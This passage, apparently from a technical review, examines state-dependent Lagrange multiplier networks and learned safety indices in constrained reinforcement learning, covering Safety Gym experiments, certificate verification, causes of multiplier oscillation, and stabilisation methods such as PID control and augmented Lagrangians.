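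This change also fixes a mismatch in feasible actor-critic, where a multiplier could grow forever at a state whose future cost depended only on later actions. With a valid index, every state has an action that satisfies its condition, so $\lambda(s)$ penalizes a violation that the action at $s$ can remove. In optimal control terms, the limit becomes a mixed constraint on the state and the action, and the multipliers of such constraints are more likely to be ordinary functions. This does not guarantee well-behaved multipliers, because a policy network still shares weights between states.

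The new method's final policies had no violations in four Safety Gym set-ups, with five runs each. CPO and two scalar-multiplier methods continued to violate the constraint at a low rate, even with a cost limit of zero. The new method had some violations early in training, and it earned lower rewards than baselines that cut through the hazards.

Another comparison used a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before the agent acts. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this filter in detail. With the filter, the agent earned about the same reward as with the multiplier method but learned more slowly. Unlike the multiplier method, the filter needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state to test alternative actions.

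On a simulated intersection, the multiplier network had four outputs for each nearby vehicle, because the model represented every vehicle by two circles and constrained each pair of circles between the two vehicles. The cost rate stayed at about 0.5 per cent. After watching the simulations, Ma and colleagues attributed this to surrounding vehicles that occasionally drove into the stopped car. They then ran the trained policy on a real vehicle controller connected to the simulator. With noise of up to 0.2 m in the other vehicles' positions and 5.6 degrees in their headings, the index changed more sharply, but the largest value of the constraint stayed at zero.

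The method relies on an index whose condition can always be met. Ma and colleagues chose its parameters using a published design rule for collision avoidance. The learner therefore needed no model, but the designer still had to know enough to apply the rule.

### Training the index as well

In *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) let the learner adjust $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ too. The algorithm has three losses besides the critic losses.

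The policy minimises the feasible actor-critic loss with $\lambda(s)\,Q_\phi(s,a)$ as its penalty, and the multiplier network maximises the average of that penalty.

The index is meant to minimise the average amount by which the best safe policy still breaks the condition:

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max\big\{0,\;\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,0\}\big\}\Big].$$

If the condition can be met in every state, the best policy meets it and $J$ is zero. If it cannot be met in some states, changing the index parameters may fix this.

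In practice, all three updates use a single Lagrangian:

$$\min_\phi\,\max_\lambda\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,\Delta_\phi(s)-v^\pi(s)\big].$$

Here $\Delta_\phi(s)$ is the constraint value, the quantity that $Q_\phi$ predicts.

The argument for this uses complementary slackness. At the optimum, the multiplier times the constraint value is zero in states where the condition can be met, and the multiplier rises to its cap, $\lambda_{\max}$, in states where the condition cannot be met. The constraint term is therefore $\lambda_{\max}J(\phi)$, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the index parameters that minimise the Lagrangian also minimise $J$.

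The Lagrangian and $J$ have the same value at the current index, but their gradients can differ. A binding constraint has a value of zero, but changing the index can change that value. The Lagrangian's gradient weights this change by $\lambda(s)$, while small changes that loosen the constraint do not affect $J$.

The earlier example with $s$ uniform on $[1,5]$ shows the difference if the limit of 3 on the action is treated as an adjustable certificate parameter. Every state can meet the limit, so $J$ is zero and gives no reason to change it. The Lagrangian update still raises the limit in proportion to the average multiplier, which is ½, until the limit reaches 5 and no longer restricts anything. This effect is small while many states have multipliers at a high cap, but it dominates once every state can satisfy the condition.

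Minimising $J$ exactly would not guarantee safety either, because $J$ measures only whether an allowed action exists. If $\sigma$ were −100 in the first index of the braking table, $\phi$ would be at most −50 at any speed up to 10 m/s, so driving straight into the obstacle would satisfy the condition. Keeping $\sigma$ and $k$ positive prevents this, since the index is then positive whenever an agent is within the minimum distance and still approaching. The learned parameters were positive, though training pushed $\sigma$ and $k$ down.

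### Three speeds again

The algorithm updates the policy every third gradient step, the multiplier network every twelfth and the index every twenty-fourth. The multipliers thus have some time to settle before an index update changes the condition they weight.

Ma and colleagues prove that the policy, multipliers and index converge with probability 1 to a local optimum. They assume deterministic dynamics, bounded states and actions, smooth networks and critics that are already accurate. As in the reachability proof, each step size must become negligible relative to the next faster one. Here the policy updates fastest and the index slowest. The algorithm clips gradients to limit the size of each update.

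The published settings do not keep this order. The policy's learning rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001, the multiplier's stays at 0.000005, and the index's falls from 0.000008 to 0.000001. After accounting for how often each is updated, the policy starts about 24 times as fast as the multiplier, but by the end the multiplier is about 1.25 times as fast as the policy. The index starts at 0.8 times the multiplier's speed, which is hardly a separate timescale, and ends at 0.1 times.

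The proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that the gradient for the multiplier network cannot be zero while any state violates its condition. This holds if every state has its own multiplier, but in a network the contributions from different states can cancel. A local minimum of $J$ can also be positive, in which case the final index is still impossible to satisfy in at least one state. The theorem therefore does not establish the abstract's stronger claim that the method converges to a valid certificate.

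### How well the learned index worked

The main experiments covered six Safety Gym environments, with five runs of each method. The joint method was the only one to reach zero violations in all of them. The same learner with an index based only on distance had the worst safety record. With an index set by hand, the learner still had some violations in environments with larger obstacles. CPO and the two scalar-multiplier methods never reached zero violations. The joint method's rewards were comparable to the other methods' when the agent had to push an object, but lower when it had to reach a goal.

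Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller test to evaluate the index separately from the whole algorithm. They simulated 100 trajectories for each index, in which an agent had to pass a single hazard on its way to a goal. A trajectory succeeded if the agent stayed out of the hazard and never reached a state where the index condition was impossible to satisfy.

| Index | $k$ | $\sigma$ | $n$ | Successes per 100 | Average tracking error |
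|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Set by hand | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 70 | 3.53 |
| From the design rule | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 100 | 3.46 |
| Learned | 0.78 | 0.096 | 1.15 | 99 | 3.38 |

The initial index had 85 successes, so training improved it. Only the distance-only index led to any trajectories entering the hazard. For the other indices, the differences in success counts, which range from 70 to 100, therefore measure how often the condition became impossible to satisfy, not how often the agent was in danger. The hand-set index and the one from the design rule differ only in the margin $\sigma$, so using 0.3 instead of 0.04 was enough to cause 30 failures.

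The joint method nearly matched the design rule without using it, and its tracking error was about 2 per cent lower. This is a modest gain for simple collision avoidance, where the rule is already available. Learning would matter more in systems for which nobody has derived such a rule, but these experiments did not include any such system.

### A multiplier that helps a motion planner

The motion planner in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a 2023 conference paper posted online in December 2025, uses an index and a multiplier function for a different purpose. Model predictive control plans a short trajectory, carries out its first action and plans again. Many planners run faster by approximating the problem around their previous trajectory, but this can leave them stuck with a poor manoeuvre, such as staying behind a slow car when overtaking would be better.

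SRMPC trains a policy with PPO and uses it to simulate a trajectory from the current state. The planner builds its approximation around this trajectory, which lets it switch to a different manoeuvre without having to follow the policy's route. The multiplier $\lambda(s)$ acts only during training, where it sets the penalty weight for violating the index condition.

The cost in that training is

$$c=\max\big\{\phi(s')-\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,0\},\,-0.1\big\}.$$

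The floor of −0.1 caps the credit for staying far below the limit, which keeps the policy from becoming too cautious. However, the constraint as written applies to the discounted sum of these costs, so safe steps can offset violations, which a one-step condition is supposed to prevent. Ignoring discounting, five steps at −0.1 could offset one violation of 0.5. The paper also sets the index parameters by hand and does not prove that the condition can always be satisfied.

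Each method was evaluated over 1,000 simulated episodes on a three-lane highway. A failure was a collision or leaving the road, and the target speed was 25 m/s.

| Traffic | Method | Failures (%) | Return per step | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Learned policy alone | 30.8 | −13.4 | 23.1 |
| | Standard planner | 62.5 | −5.1 | 24.4 |
| | SRMPC | 21.5 | −3.1 | 24.6 |
| Dense | Learned policy alone | 54.0 | −16.4 | 22.5 |
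| | Standard planner | 78.8 | −2.4 | 24.8 |
| | SRMPC | 35.3 | −4.0 | 24.5 |

The combination was safer than either component, but it still failed in more than a fifth of episodes in light traffic. By the end of training, the policy with the index and multiplier had less than half the failure rate of plain PPO. Neither comparison includes a scalar multiplier, so the improvement could come from the index, from having any safety penalty, or from the multiplier's dependence on the state. The paper did not measure computing time, and simulating the policy's trajectory was slow in the software it used.

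### Certificates checked only on samples

A certificate's guarantee holds only if its condition can be satisfied in every state of the region it protects, but the joint method's loss covers only the states that the agent visits. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the general objection that learning a certificate provides no more of a formal guarantee than learning a controller.

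Ma and colleagues checked their learned index in two ways. In the task with one hazard, they divided the states and actions into a fine grid and searched for states where no action met the condition. These states hardly overlapped with those the agent visited from three different sets of starting positions. They also compared the region where the index is zero or negative with the largest feasible region from a numerical reachability calculation, for three headings of the agent. The learned region lay inside the largest one, whereas the region from the hand-set index included states where a violation was unavoidable.

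The second check is more reassuring because it does not depend on which states the agent visited, but it is practical only in small systems. The learned region was also smaller than the largest feasible one, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' criticism that certificates with a form fixed in advance are conservative. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the limited form of the index and partly to the pursuit of reward.

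They also see an advantage in covering only the visited states, since an index that doesn't have to work everywhere can be less cautious. This holds as long as the machine stays among familiar states. They suggest that the one failure in their 100 trajectories may have come from a difference between the training and test states. Even without such a difference, one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5 per cent, and no failures in 100 would be compatible with a rate of about 3 per cent.

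Samples can support a stronger conclusion if the condition's value can change only so quickly between states. If the condition holds at a sampled state with a margin of 0.2, and its value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it holds everywhere within 0.1 of that state. With enough samples, these neighborhoods cover the whole region. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) develops a certificate of this kind with a stated level of confidence, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten state variables, halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 1,024.

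Formal verification checks a certificate over whole regions of the state space instead of at individual points. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this by bounding a network's output for all inputs in a region. Other researchers alternate between a learner, which proposes a policy and a certificate, and a verifier, which checks them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that such checks often require too much computation for complex tasks, and instead verifies the certificate during operation. It uses networks that are linear within each small region of the state space, so the verifier can focus on the part near the current state. If a check fails, the machine still needs a safe fallback.

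Another approach is to accept that the learned certificate may be wrong in places. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* searches a trained network with one hidden layer for a smaller region that the system provably stays inside. A certificate that is only mostly right could then still provide a guarantee, but for fewer states.

An index with three parameters is much easier to analyse than a network. For collision avoidance in two dimensions, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that its design rule leaves at least one allowed action in every state, given its assumptions about the system. Ma and colleagues propose neural indices as future work, which would allow better-shaped regions but be harder to analyse. Formally checking the one-step condition also requires a model of which states an action can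 lead to, and the joint method was designed for systems where no such model is available.

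## Why multiplier networks are unstable to train

Ma and colleagues started training feasible actor-critic's multiplier network late and updated it rarely, but they still listed oscillation among the method's unsolved problems. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues called stable training of multiplier networks an open challenge, then presented their own remedy. At least six mechanisms contribute to the instability. Some also affect scalar multipliers, and others arise because many states share one set of weights.

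### The multiplier lags behind the policy

Dual ascent adds up past violations, so the multiplier partly reflects policies that training has already replaced. Control engineers call this integral control, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the oscillation of scalar multipliers to it.

The toy machine from the first section shows the effect. It earns $10x-x^2/2$ at speed $x$, with a limit of 6, and it approached the limit smoothly because it chose the best speed for each new multiplier. Suppose that it instead changes speed gradually, by following the gradient:

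$$\dot x=10-x-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha(x-6),$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x+\dot x+\alpha(x-6)=0,$$

which also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier rises for as long as the speed is above 6, so it peaks only when the speed is back at the limit. If the machine starts at speed 10 with $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=1$, the multiplier peaks at 5.2, although the correct value is 4, and the speed drops to 5.3 before recovering. With $\alpha=10$, the peak is 13.6 and the speed drops to 3.6. There is no overshoot if $\alpha$ is ¼ or less.

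The friction that damps the oscillations here comes from the curvature of the reward. In the general equation, which Stooke and colleagues take from Platt and Barr (1988), the friction is the curvature of the objective plus $\lambda$ times the curvature of the constraint. A policy network's objective may be flat or curve the wrong way, and then the oscillations can persist or grow. In one run where Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout. They proposed a more responsive update rule, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that oscillation and lag remain a problem even with that rule.

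### Violations in one state move the multipliers of others

A multiplier network has the same lag, and its shared weights also spread each update to other states. Averaging the earlier formula for one sampled state over a batch of $N$ states $s_i$ with violations $\delta_i$ gives the approximate change in the multiplier at any state $s$:

$$\Delta\lambda(s)\approx\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}k(s,s_i)\,\delta_i,\qquad k(s,s')=\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(s').$$

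The number $k(s,s')$ measures how similarly the network treats states $s$ and $s'$. Each multiplier therefore moves by a similarity-weighted average of the violations across the batch.

Suppose a batch contains a hazardous state with a violation of 1 and a safe neighbour with a violation of −0.2. The step size is 0.1, each state has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the two have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. The safe state's multiplier changes by

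$$\tfrac{0.1}{2}\,(0.8\times1-0.2)=0.03.$$

With separate multipliers, the safe state's multiplier would change by $\tfrac{0.1}{2}\times(-0.2)=-0.01$. The network instead raises it, even though that state's cost is already below the limit, and would do so at any similarity above 0.2. The hazardous state's multiplier rises by 0.042, slightly less than the 0.05 it would gain with separate multipliers.

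Larger batches make the coupling stronger. Suppose 100 states all have a similarity of 0.8 with one another. If they all have the same violation, their multipliers rise about 80 times as fast as separate multipliers would. If the violations differ but add up to zero, the multipliers move apart at a fifth of the rate of separate multipliers. The network thus learns the overall level of the multipliers about 400 times as fast as the differences between them. A step size small enough to stop the overall level from overshooting makes the network very slow to learn the differences, which are the reason for using a network.

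The output function can add further delay. With a softplus output, the slope is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, which is close to zero when the multiplier is, and the multiplier's response to a violation in its own state is proportional to the square of this slope. Other things being equal, a multiplier of 0.01 responds about 7,500 times more slowly than a multiplier of 2. A hazard that appears in a state where the network has learned a multiplier near zero may therefore go almost unpenalised for a long time. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, which changes these figures but does not remove the coupling.

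Zhang and colleagues argue that the network distorts the intended multiplier update for each state and spreads overshoots to neighbouring states. In their ablation, training oscillated more when they updated the network by gradient ascent instead of regression, which supports this explanation.

### Penalties fade once the policy avoids a hazard

Training data change with the policy. Once the agent has learned to avoid a hazard, new batches contain few states near it and many safe states. In a network, updates at those safe states can lower the multiplier at the hazard, whereas a separate multiplier for each state would keep its value until the agent returned to that state.

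In the example with two states, suppose the batches now contain only copies of the safe neighbour, which is still 0.2 below its limit. Each update lowers the neighbour's multiplier by 0.02 and the hazard's by 0.016. If the neighbour's multiplier starts at 1, it reaches zero after 50 updates. By then the hazard's multiplier has fallen by 0.8, although the hazard is as dangerous as before. The policy may then return to the hazard and violate the constraint, which would raise the multipliers again.

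Zhang and colleagues say this forgetting is one way a network makes oscillation worse, but they do not test it separately. A large replay buffer should slow the forgetting because it keeps old encounters with the hazard in the training data. Their buffer held 2 million transitions in runs of 4 million steps. On-policy methods lack this protection because they keep no old data. Recording the multipliers at a fixed set of hazardous states during training would show how much forgetting occurs.

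### Errors in the cost critic

Feasible actor-critic updates its multiplier using the cost critic's estimate of the constraint violation. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes biased value estimates as a weakness of off-policy methods in general, including soft actor-critic with a scalar multiplier. Seo's master's thesis, *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), argues that inaccurate cost estimates make a multiplier network's updates unstable, which in turn makes the policy updates unreliable.

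Zhang and colleagues use the higher of two cost estimates, which guards against underestimates but biases the result upward. Suppose the true cost is zero and each critic has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher of the two estimates then averages 0.056. Under a limit of zero, this bias would raise the multiplier forever in a perfectly safe state. Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1 is larger than this bias, but smaller than the 0.113 that would result if the errors were twice as large.

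The policy's loss multiplies the estimated cost by the multiplier, which also magnifies any error in that estimate. With a multiplier of 100, an error of 0.05 in the estimated cost of an action changes that action's score by 5. The policy may then move to states that the critic has rarely seen, where its errors are larger.

Seo avoids the critic at this step by updating the multipliers from observed costs. The method adds a multiplier network to PPO and compares the cost incurred in each state with a limit on that cost. However, the immediate cost is zero until the agent enters a hazard, so the multiplier has no direct reason to rise on the way there. In Seo's test episodes the output nevertheless rose as the agent approached obstacles. Shared weights could explain this, since they carry the penalty from inside the hazard to similar states outside it. Here the coupling between states is useful.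 (The update in the thesis's pseudocode omits the gradient $\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)$ and so, as printed, would change every weight by the same amount.)

### States that never stop violating

If each state had its own multiplier, the multiplier for an infeasible state would diverge without affecting the others. In a network, the states share weights, so every update that raises the infeasible state's multiplier changes those weights and can alter the multipliers for other states.

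Suppose the hazardous state in the example is infeasible and its violation stays at 1. If its safe neighbour stays 0.2 below the limit, the neighbour's multiplier rises by 0.03 per update and reaches 30 after 1,000 updates. It stops rising only if the policy becomes cautious enough in the safe state to increase the slack from 0.2 to 0.8. The network may eventually learn to separate the two states, which lowers their similarity, but it learns the differences between similar states most slowly.

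Infeasible states can be common, as with the cart between two walls. When each dangerous step has a cost of 1 and the limit on accumulated cost is below 1, every state inside a hazard is also infeasible, because the current step alone exceeds the limit. Each crash during exploration then adds infeasible states to the replay buffer, and they keep raising the multipliers while they remain there. Ma and colleagues' limit of 10 in Safety Gym avoids this because an agent that leaves the hazard promptly can still meet it.

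### With a limit of zero, multipliers only rise

Designers who want no violations set the limit to zero. *AutoCost* (2023) points out that a strict limit of zero on expected cost is equivalent to statewise safety, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero everywhere. At that limit, a scalar multiplier imposes the same constraint as a multiplier network, and the network affects only how the penalty varies between states.

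But this limit leaves dual ascent with no way to lower a multiplier. With $v_C^{\pi}(s)\ge0$ and $d=0$, the update for a separate multiplier is

$$\lambda_{k+1}(s)=\lambda_k(s)+\alpha\,v_C^{\pi_k}(s)\ge\lambda_k(s).$$

After $K$ updates, the multiplier equals its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the cost values so far. Soft actor-critic's policy is stochastic, so some chance of a violation often remains, and then the sum keeps growing.

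In a network, the multiplier's update is $\Delta\lambda(s)\approx\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i k(s,s_i)\,v_C^{\pi}(s_i)$, which cannot be negative if every similarity $k(s,s_i)$ is nonnegative. A multiplier can still fall if some similarities are negative or the critic's estimate drops below zero, but neither means the state has become safer. The forgetting described above largely disappears because it requires slack. Adding a small tolerance restores the slack and some of the forgetting.

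Convergence theory usually excludes this case. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes a form of Slater's condition in which some policy keeps every expected violation at or below $-\delta$ for some $\delta>0$, and no such policy exists here.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain the instability for a scalar multiplier in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. Wherever the policy still violates the constraint, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ grows to 1,000, this gradient is 1,000 times as large as it would be with $\lambda = 1$, which destabilises training.

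*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point and explains why dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ does not solve the problem. The division keeps the penalty bounded but reduces the original objective's weight to $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1 per cent at $\lambda=99$ and 0.1 per cent at $\lambda=999$. Because the multiplier never falls, the policy learns less and less about its task.

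The same paper tested a scalar multiplier with a limit of zero, using Stooke and colleagues' update rule with hand-tuned settings. A simulated one-legged hopper had to move to a target and stay there without stooping or tipping over. Some of the random starting states may have been infeasible.

| Method | Episodes without a violation (%) | Episodes that reached and held the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
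| PPO without a penalty | 0 | 89 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 | 68 | 66 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Scalar multiplier, limit of zero | 72 | 9 |
| The paper's method, without a multiplier | 83 | 84 |

With the scalar multiplier, the hopper was fairly safe but almost never finished the task. One would expect this if the multiplier had grown too large, although success rates alone cannot confirm it. The fixed penalties show more directly that penalising violations heavily can reduce safety, since raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made the hopper far less safe. The paper's tentative explanation is that the larger penalties destabilised training.

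### Learning rates and starting values

Seo's thesis contains the most direct experiments on how a multiplier network's settings affect training. The experiments used PPO with a multiplier network on Safety Gym's Point Goal task, in which a robot drives to a goal among obstacles. Training ran for 1,000 epochs of 30,000 steps, with a policy learning rate of 0.0003.

Return eventually collapsed at two of the three learning rates tested for the multiplier network, 0.003 and 0.03, but not at the lowest, 0.0003. At 0.003, the average multiplier rose steadily from about 200 at epoch 400 to about 500 at epoch 1,000, while return declined. At 0.03, the multiplier grew rapidly and fluctuated widely, and training was highly unstable. A limit of zero would produce a steady rise like the one at 0.003, but the thesis does not state the limit for these runs.

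Seo also varied the bias of the network's last layer, which sets the multiplier's starting value in every state. With a bias of 0, the first 300 epochs resembled training without a constraint, and then the return fell as the multiplier grew. A bias of 20 gave the best balance of return and cost. At 40 and 60, the early penalties were so high that the policy settled on poor behaviour. The runs that started at 0 and 20 ended with similar multipliers, but the run from 0 had higher costs, so the outcome depended on the timing of the penalty as well as its final size.

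These settings did not work on Car Button, a harder task in which a car presses buttons among moving obstacles. A bias of 20 made training unstable, so Seo set the bias back to 0.

A third experiment, on the Car Goal task, varied feasible actor-critic's entropy weight, which sets the bonus for random actions. At a weight of 0.001, the return rose for about 200 epochs and then declined towards zero. Seo attributes this to the bonus rewarding random actions while the multiplier penalises the risky ones. The later comparisons use a weight of 0.00001. The multiplier network's learning rate in these runs was 0.00000005, 100 to 1,000 times lower than the rates Ma and colleagues used. The poor results may therefore be due more to these settings than to the algorithm.

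All this evidence comes from three tasks, each setting was varied on only one of them, and the thesis does not report how many times each run was repeated. The evidence shows that the results are sensitive to the multiplier's settings, but not which of the six mechanisms is responsible.

### Do networks oscillate more than scalar multipliers?

The scalar multiplier also oscillated strongly in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 training curves, which cover eight tasks with five runs each. On two tasks they compare stability more closely, but only between feasible actor-critic and the new method, so the comparison does not measure how much instability the network adds.

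If training oscillates, separate runs will tend to stop at different points in the cycle, so the spread of their final results is a rough indication of oscillation. By this measure, Ma and colleagues' 2021 results are mixed. On Point-Button, the standard deviation of the danger rate was 1.8 percentage points with the multiplier network, compared with 5.4 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.9 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Car-Goal, the multiplier network had the largest standard deviation of the three, at 2.5 points.

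In two experiments, however, training was steadier with a state-dependent multiplier. In Bohez and colleagues' experiment with a simulated Minitaur robot, training fluctuated less when the multiplier depended on the state. On Car Button, Seo's multiplier network trained more steadily than PPO with a scalar multiplier, which was unstable between epochs 300 and 600 before recovering.

In both cases the multipliers had room to fall. The Minitaur could walk faster than its target of 0.5 m/s, which produced slack and lowered the multiplier. Seo allowed a cost of 0.3 per step on Car Button. Driving through a hazard costs at most 0.2 per step under the thesis's cost function, so only collisions with moving obstacles or presses of the wrong button exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1 on accumulated cost leaves far less room. A state with a cost value of 10 exceeds that limit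 by 9.9, so one update there raises its multiplier by the same amount that 99 updates in a perfectly safe state would lower it.

Bohez and colleagues also bounded the multiplier and divided the objective by $1+\lambda$, which prevented very large policy gradients. This division shrinks the weight on the rest of the objective toward zero as $\lambda$ grows, but that mattered less because the multiplier could fall again. They started the multiplier at its maximum, so the penalty was strong from the beginning of training. Steady walking may also suit a shared network unusually well, because the robot passes through similar states at every stride and probably needs similar multipliers in most of them. By contrast, states on either side of an obstacle's edge need very different multipliers.

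None of these experiments varied the limit while holding the algorithm and task fixed, so the importance of slack is an inference. The Minitaur's smooth curve may also hide some oscillation, because it shows average speed. If the robot's speed rises in some states while it falls in others, the average can stay near 0.5 m/s.

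## Methods for stabilising multiplier networks

The simplest remedy for an overshooting multiplier is to update it more slowly. Ma and colleagues did this for feasible actor-critic, and others have tried different starting values, caps and feedback controllers. Most of this work concerns scalar multipliers. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method designed for multiplier networks. It combines a quadratic penalty with a new training loss.

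### Slower updates, starting values and caps

Under dual ascent, a multiplier that never reaches zero equals its starting value plus the step size $\alpha$ times the total violation so far. The toy machine's multiplier must climb from 0 to 4, so the machine must accumulate a total violation of $4/\alpha$, with time below the limit counting as negative. This total is 16 at $\alpha=\tfrac14$, the fastest rate without overshoot, and 400 at $\alpha=0.01$. A smaller step size makes the multiplier steadier but keeps the machine over the limit for longer.

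Slow updates may not be enough to stabilise a multiplier network. When Seo reran feasible actor-critic, the published settings set the multiplier network's learning rate to a hundredth of the policy's. On the Car Goal task, the cost still fluctuated strongly throughout training, while two PPO-based methods reduced it steadily. On Car Button, the policy did not improve until about epoch 800, and then its cost rose along with its return. The methods also used different base algorithms, so the multiplier may not be the only cause.

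A better starting value reduces the total violation that accumulates while the multiplier rises. If the toy machine's multiplier starts at 3, that total falls to $1/\alpha$. But designers rarely know the right value in advance, and a bias in a network's last layer raises the multiplier in every state, including safe ones. To bring a safe state's multiplier down from 20 to 0, dual ascent needs a total slack of $20/\alpha$. A limit of zero leaves no slack, so a separate multiplier could never fall below its starting value. This may be why a bias of 20 helped on one of Seo's tasks and destabilised another.

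Ma and colleagues delay training the multiplier network until the estimated costs approach the limit. An untrained critic's estimates usually start near zero, so with their limit of 10, the delay gives the critic time to learn. With a limit of zero or 0.1, the delay would end almost immediately. They report that the delay and the less frequent updates significantly improved stability, but they do not show runs without these changes.

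Capping the multiplier prevents extreme penalties but can permit violations. In the earlier example with $s$ uniform on $[1,5]$ and a limit of 3 on the action, the correct multiplier rises to 2 at $s=5$. With a cap of 1, the action exceeds the limit in every state above 4, by as much as 1. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar dilemma for fixed penalties. The penalty must exceed the optimal multiplier to enforce the constraint exactly, but a larger penalty magnifies estimation errors.

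### Controllers for a single multiplier

Dual ascent responds only to accumulated violation. The PID method of Stooke and colleagues adds two terms, one proportional to the current violation and one to the latest increase in cost:

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_I\,(\text{accumulated violation})+K_P\,(\text{current violation})+K_D\,(\text{increase in cost})\}.$$

If the toy machine starts at speed 10 with $K_I=K_P=1$ and $K_D=0$, the violation is 4, so the multiplier starts at 4. As the machine slows, the integral term grows exactly as fast as the proportional term shrinks, so the multiplier stays at 4 and the speed falls smoothly to 6. With the integral term alone, the multiplier overshot to 5.2. The two terms balance exactly only because of the numbers chosen, but in general the proportional term damps movement in the directions that change the constraint.

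In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, proportional control removed most of the cost oscillation when a four-legged robot pressed buttons under cost limits from 50 to 200. It also reduced total violation on four tasks over a wide range of $K_I$. A large $K_I$ alone could remove the oscillation too, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the return fell.

Later comparisons are less favourable to the PID method. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary scalar multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without it. In the eight tasks that Dai and colleagues tested, both methods kept the average cost below the limit, but PID had the lower return on five.

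Dai and colleagues' own method, augmented PPO, adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, which acts much like the proportional term. On seven of the eight tasks, it had the highest or joint highest return among the methods that met the cost limit, although many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

Two newer controllers replace PID. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, predict how the next $N$ policy updates would respond to different multipliers. They choose the sequence that minimises

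$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\big(C_i^2+R\lambda_i^2\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the predicted violation, then apply the first multiplier and predict again. On a double integrator and a cart-pole, the feasible region was up to 7.2 per cent larger than with PID, with comparable reward. Their optimality theorem assumes strong convexity and leaves out the term $R\lambda_i^2$, which pulls the multiplier below its correct value. If the toy machine responds perfectly to each multiplier and $R=0.1$, the best constant multiplier is 3.64 instead of 4, and the speed settles at 6.36.

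The other controller, from January 2026 work by Zhang and colleagues, uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Their framework includes dual ascent and PID as special cases, and they report reductions of up to 74 per cent in the number of violations and 67 per cent in average cost.

A scalar PID controller cannot be copied directly to every state, because it would need the accumulated violation and the previous cost for states that the agent may never visit again. A multiplier network can approximate the accumulated violation, and the cost critic can estimate the current violation in any state. The increase in cost is harder to obtain, though comparing the critic with an older copy of itself would give a rough estimate.

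Tuning is a bigger obstacle than storage. In the earlier example with 100 similar states, a network learned the overall level of the multipliers about 400 times as fast as the differences between them. A setting that damps the overall level may therefore have little effect on the differences. A statewise controller also has noisier cost estimates, because it relies on a critic's estimate for each state, while a scalar controller averages costs over many episodes. The proportional term multiplies any error in the critic's estimate.

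The scale of the reward causes a similar problem. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's. With this change, their learning curves were nearly identical when they multiplied or divided the reward by 10. But the right ratio for a multiplier network may vary from state to state, in which case a single average cannot fit every state.

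### A quadratic penalty in every state

Zhang and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) extends the approach of augmented PPO to a multiplier function. The constraint value in state $s$, written $F^{\pi}(s)$, must be at most zero. In their experiments, it is the cost value minus a small tolerance.

The derivation first turns the inequality into an equation by adding a non-negative slack $p(s)$, so that $F^{\pi}(s)+p(s)=0$. The augmented Lagrangian is then

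$$-J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\lambda(s)\big(F^{\pi}(s)+p(s)\big)+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(F^{\pi}(s)+p(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\rho>0$ sets the strength of the quadratic penalty. For a fixed state, the bracket is a parabola in $p$, and its lowest permitted point is

$$p(s)=\max\Big\{-\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}-F^{\pi}(s),\,0\Big\}.$$

Substituting this value eliminates the slack, so no network has to learn it. The bracket becomes

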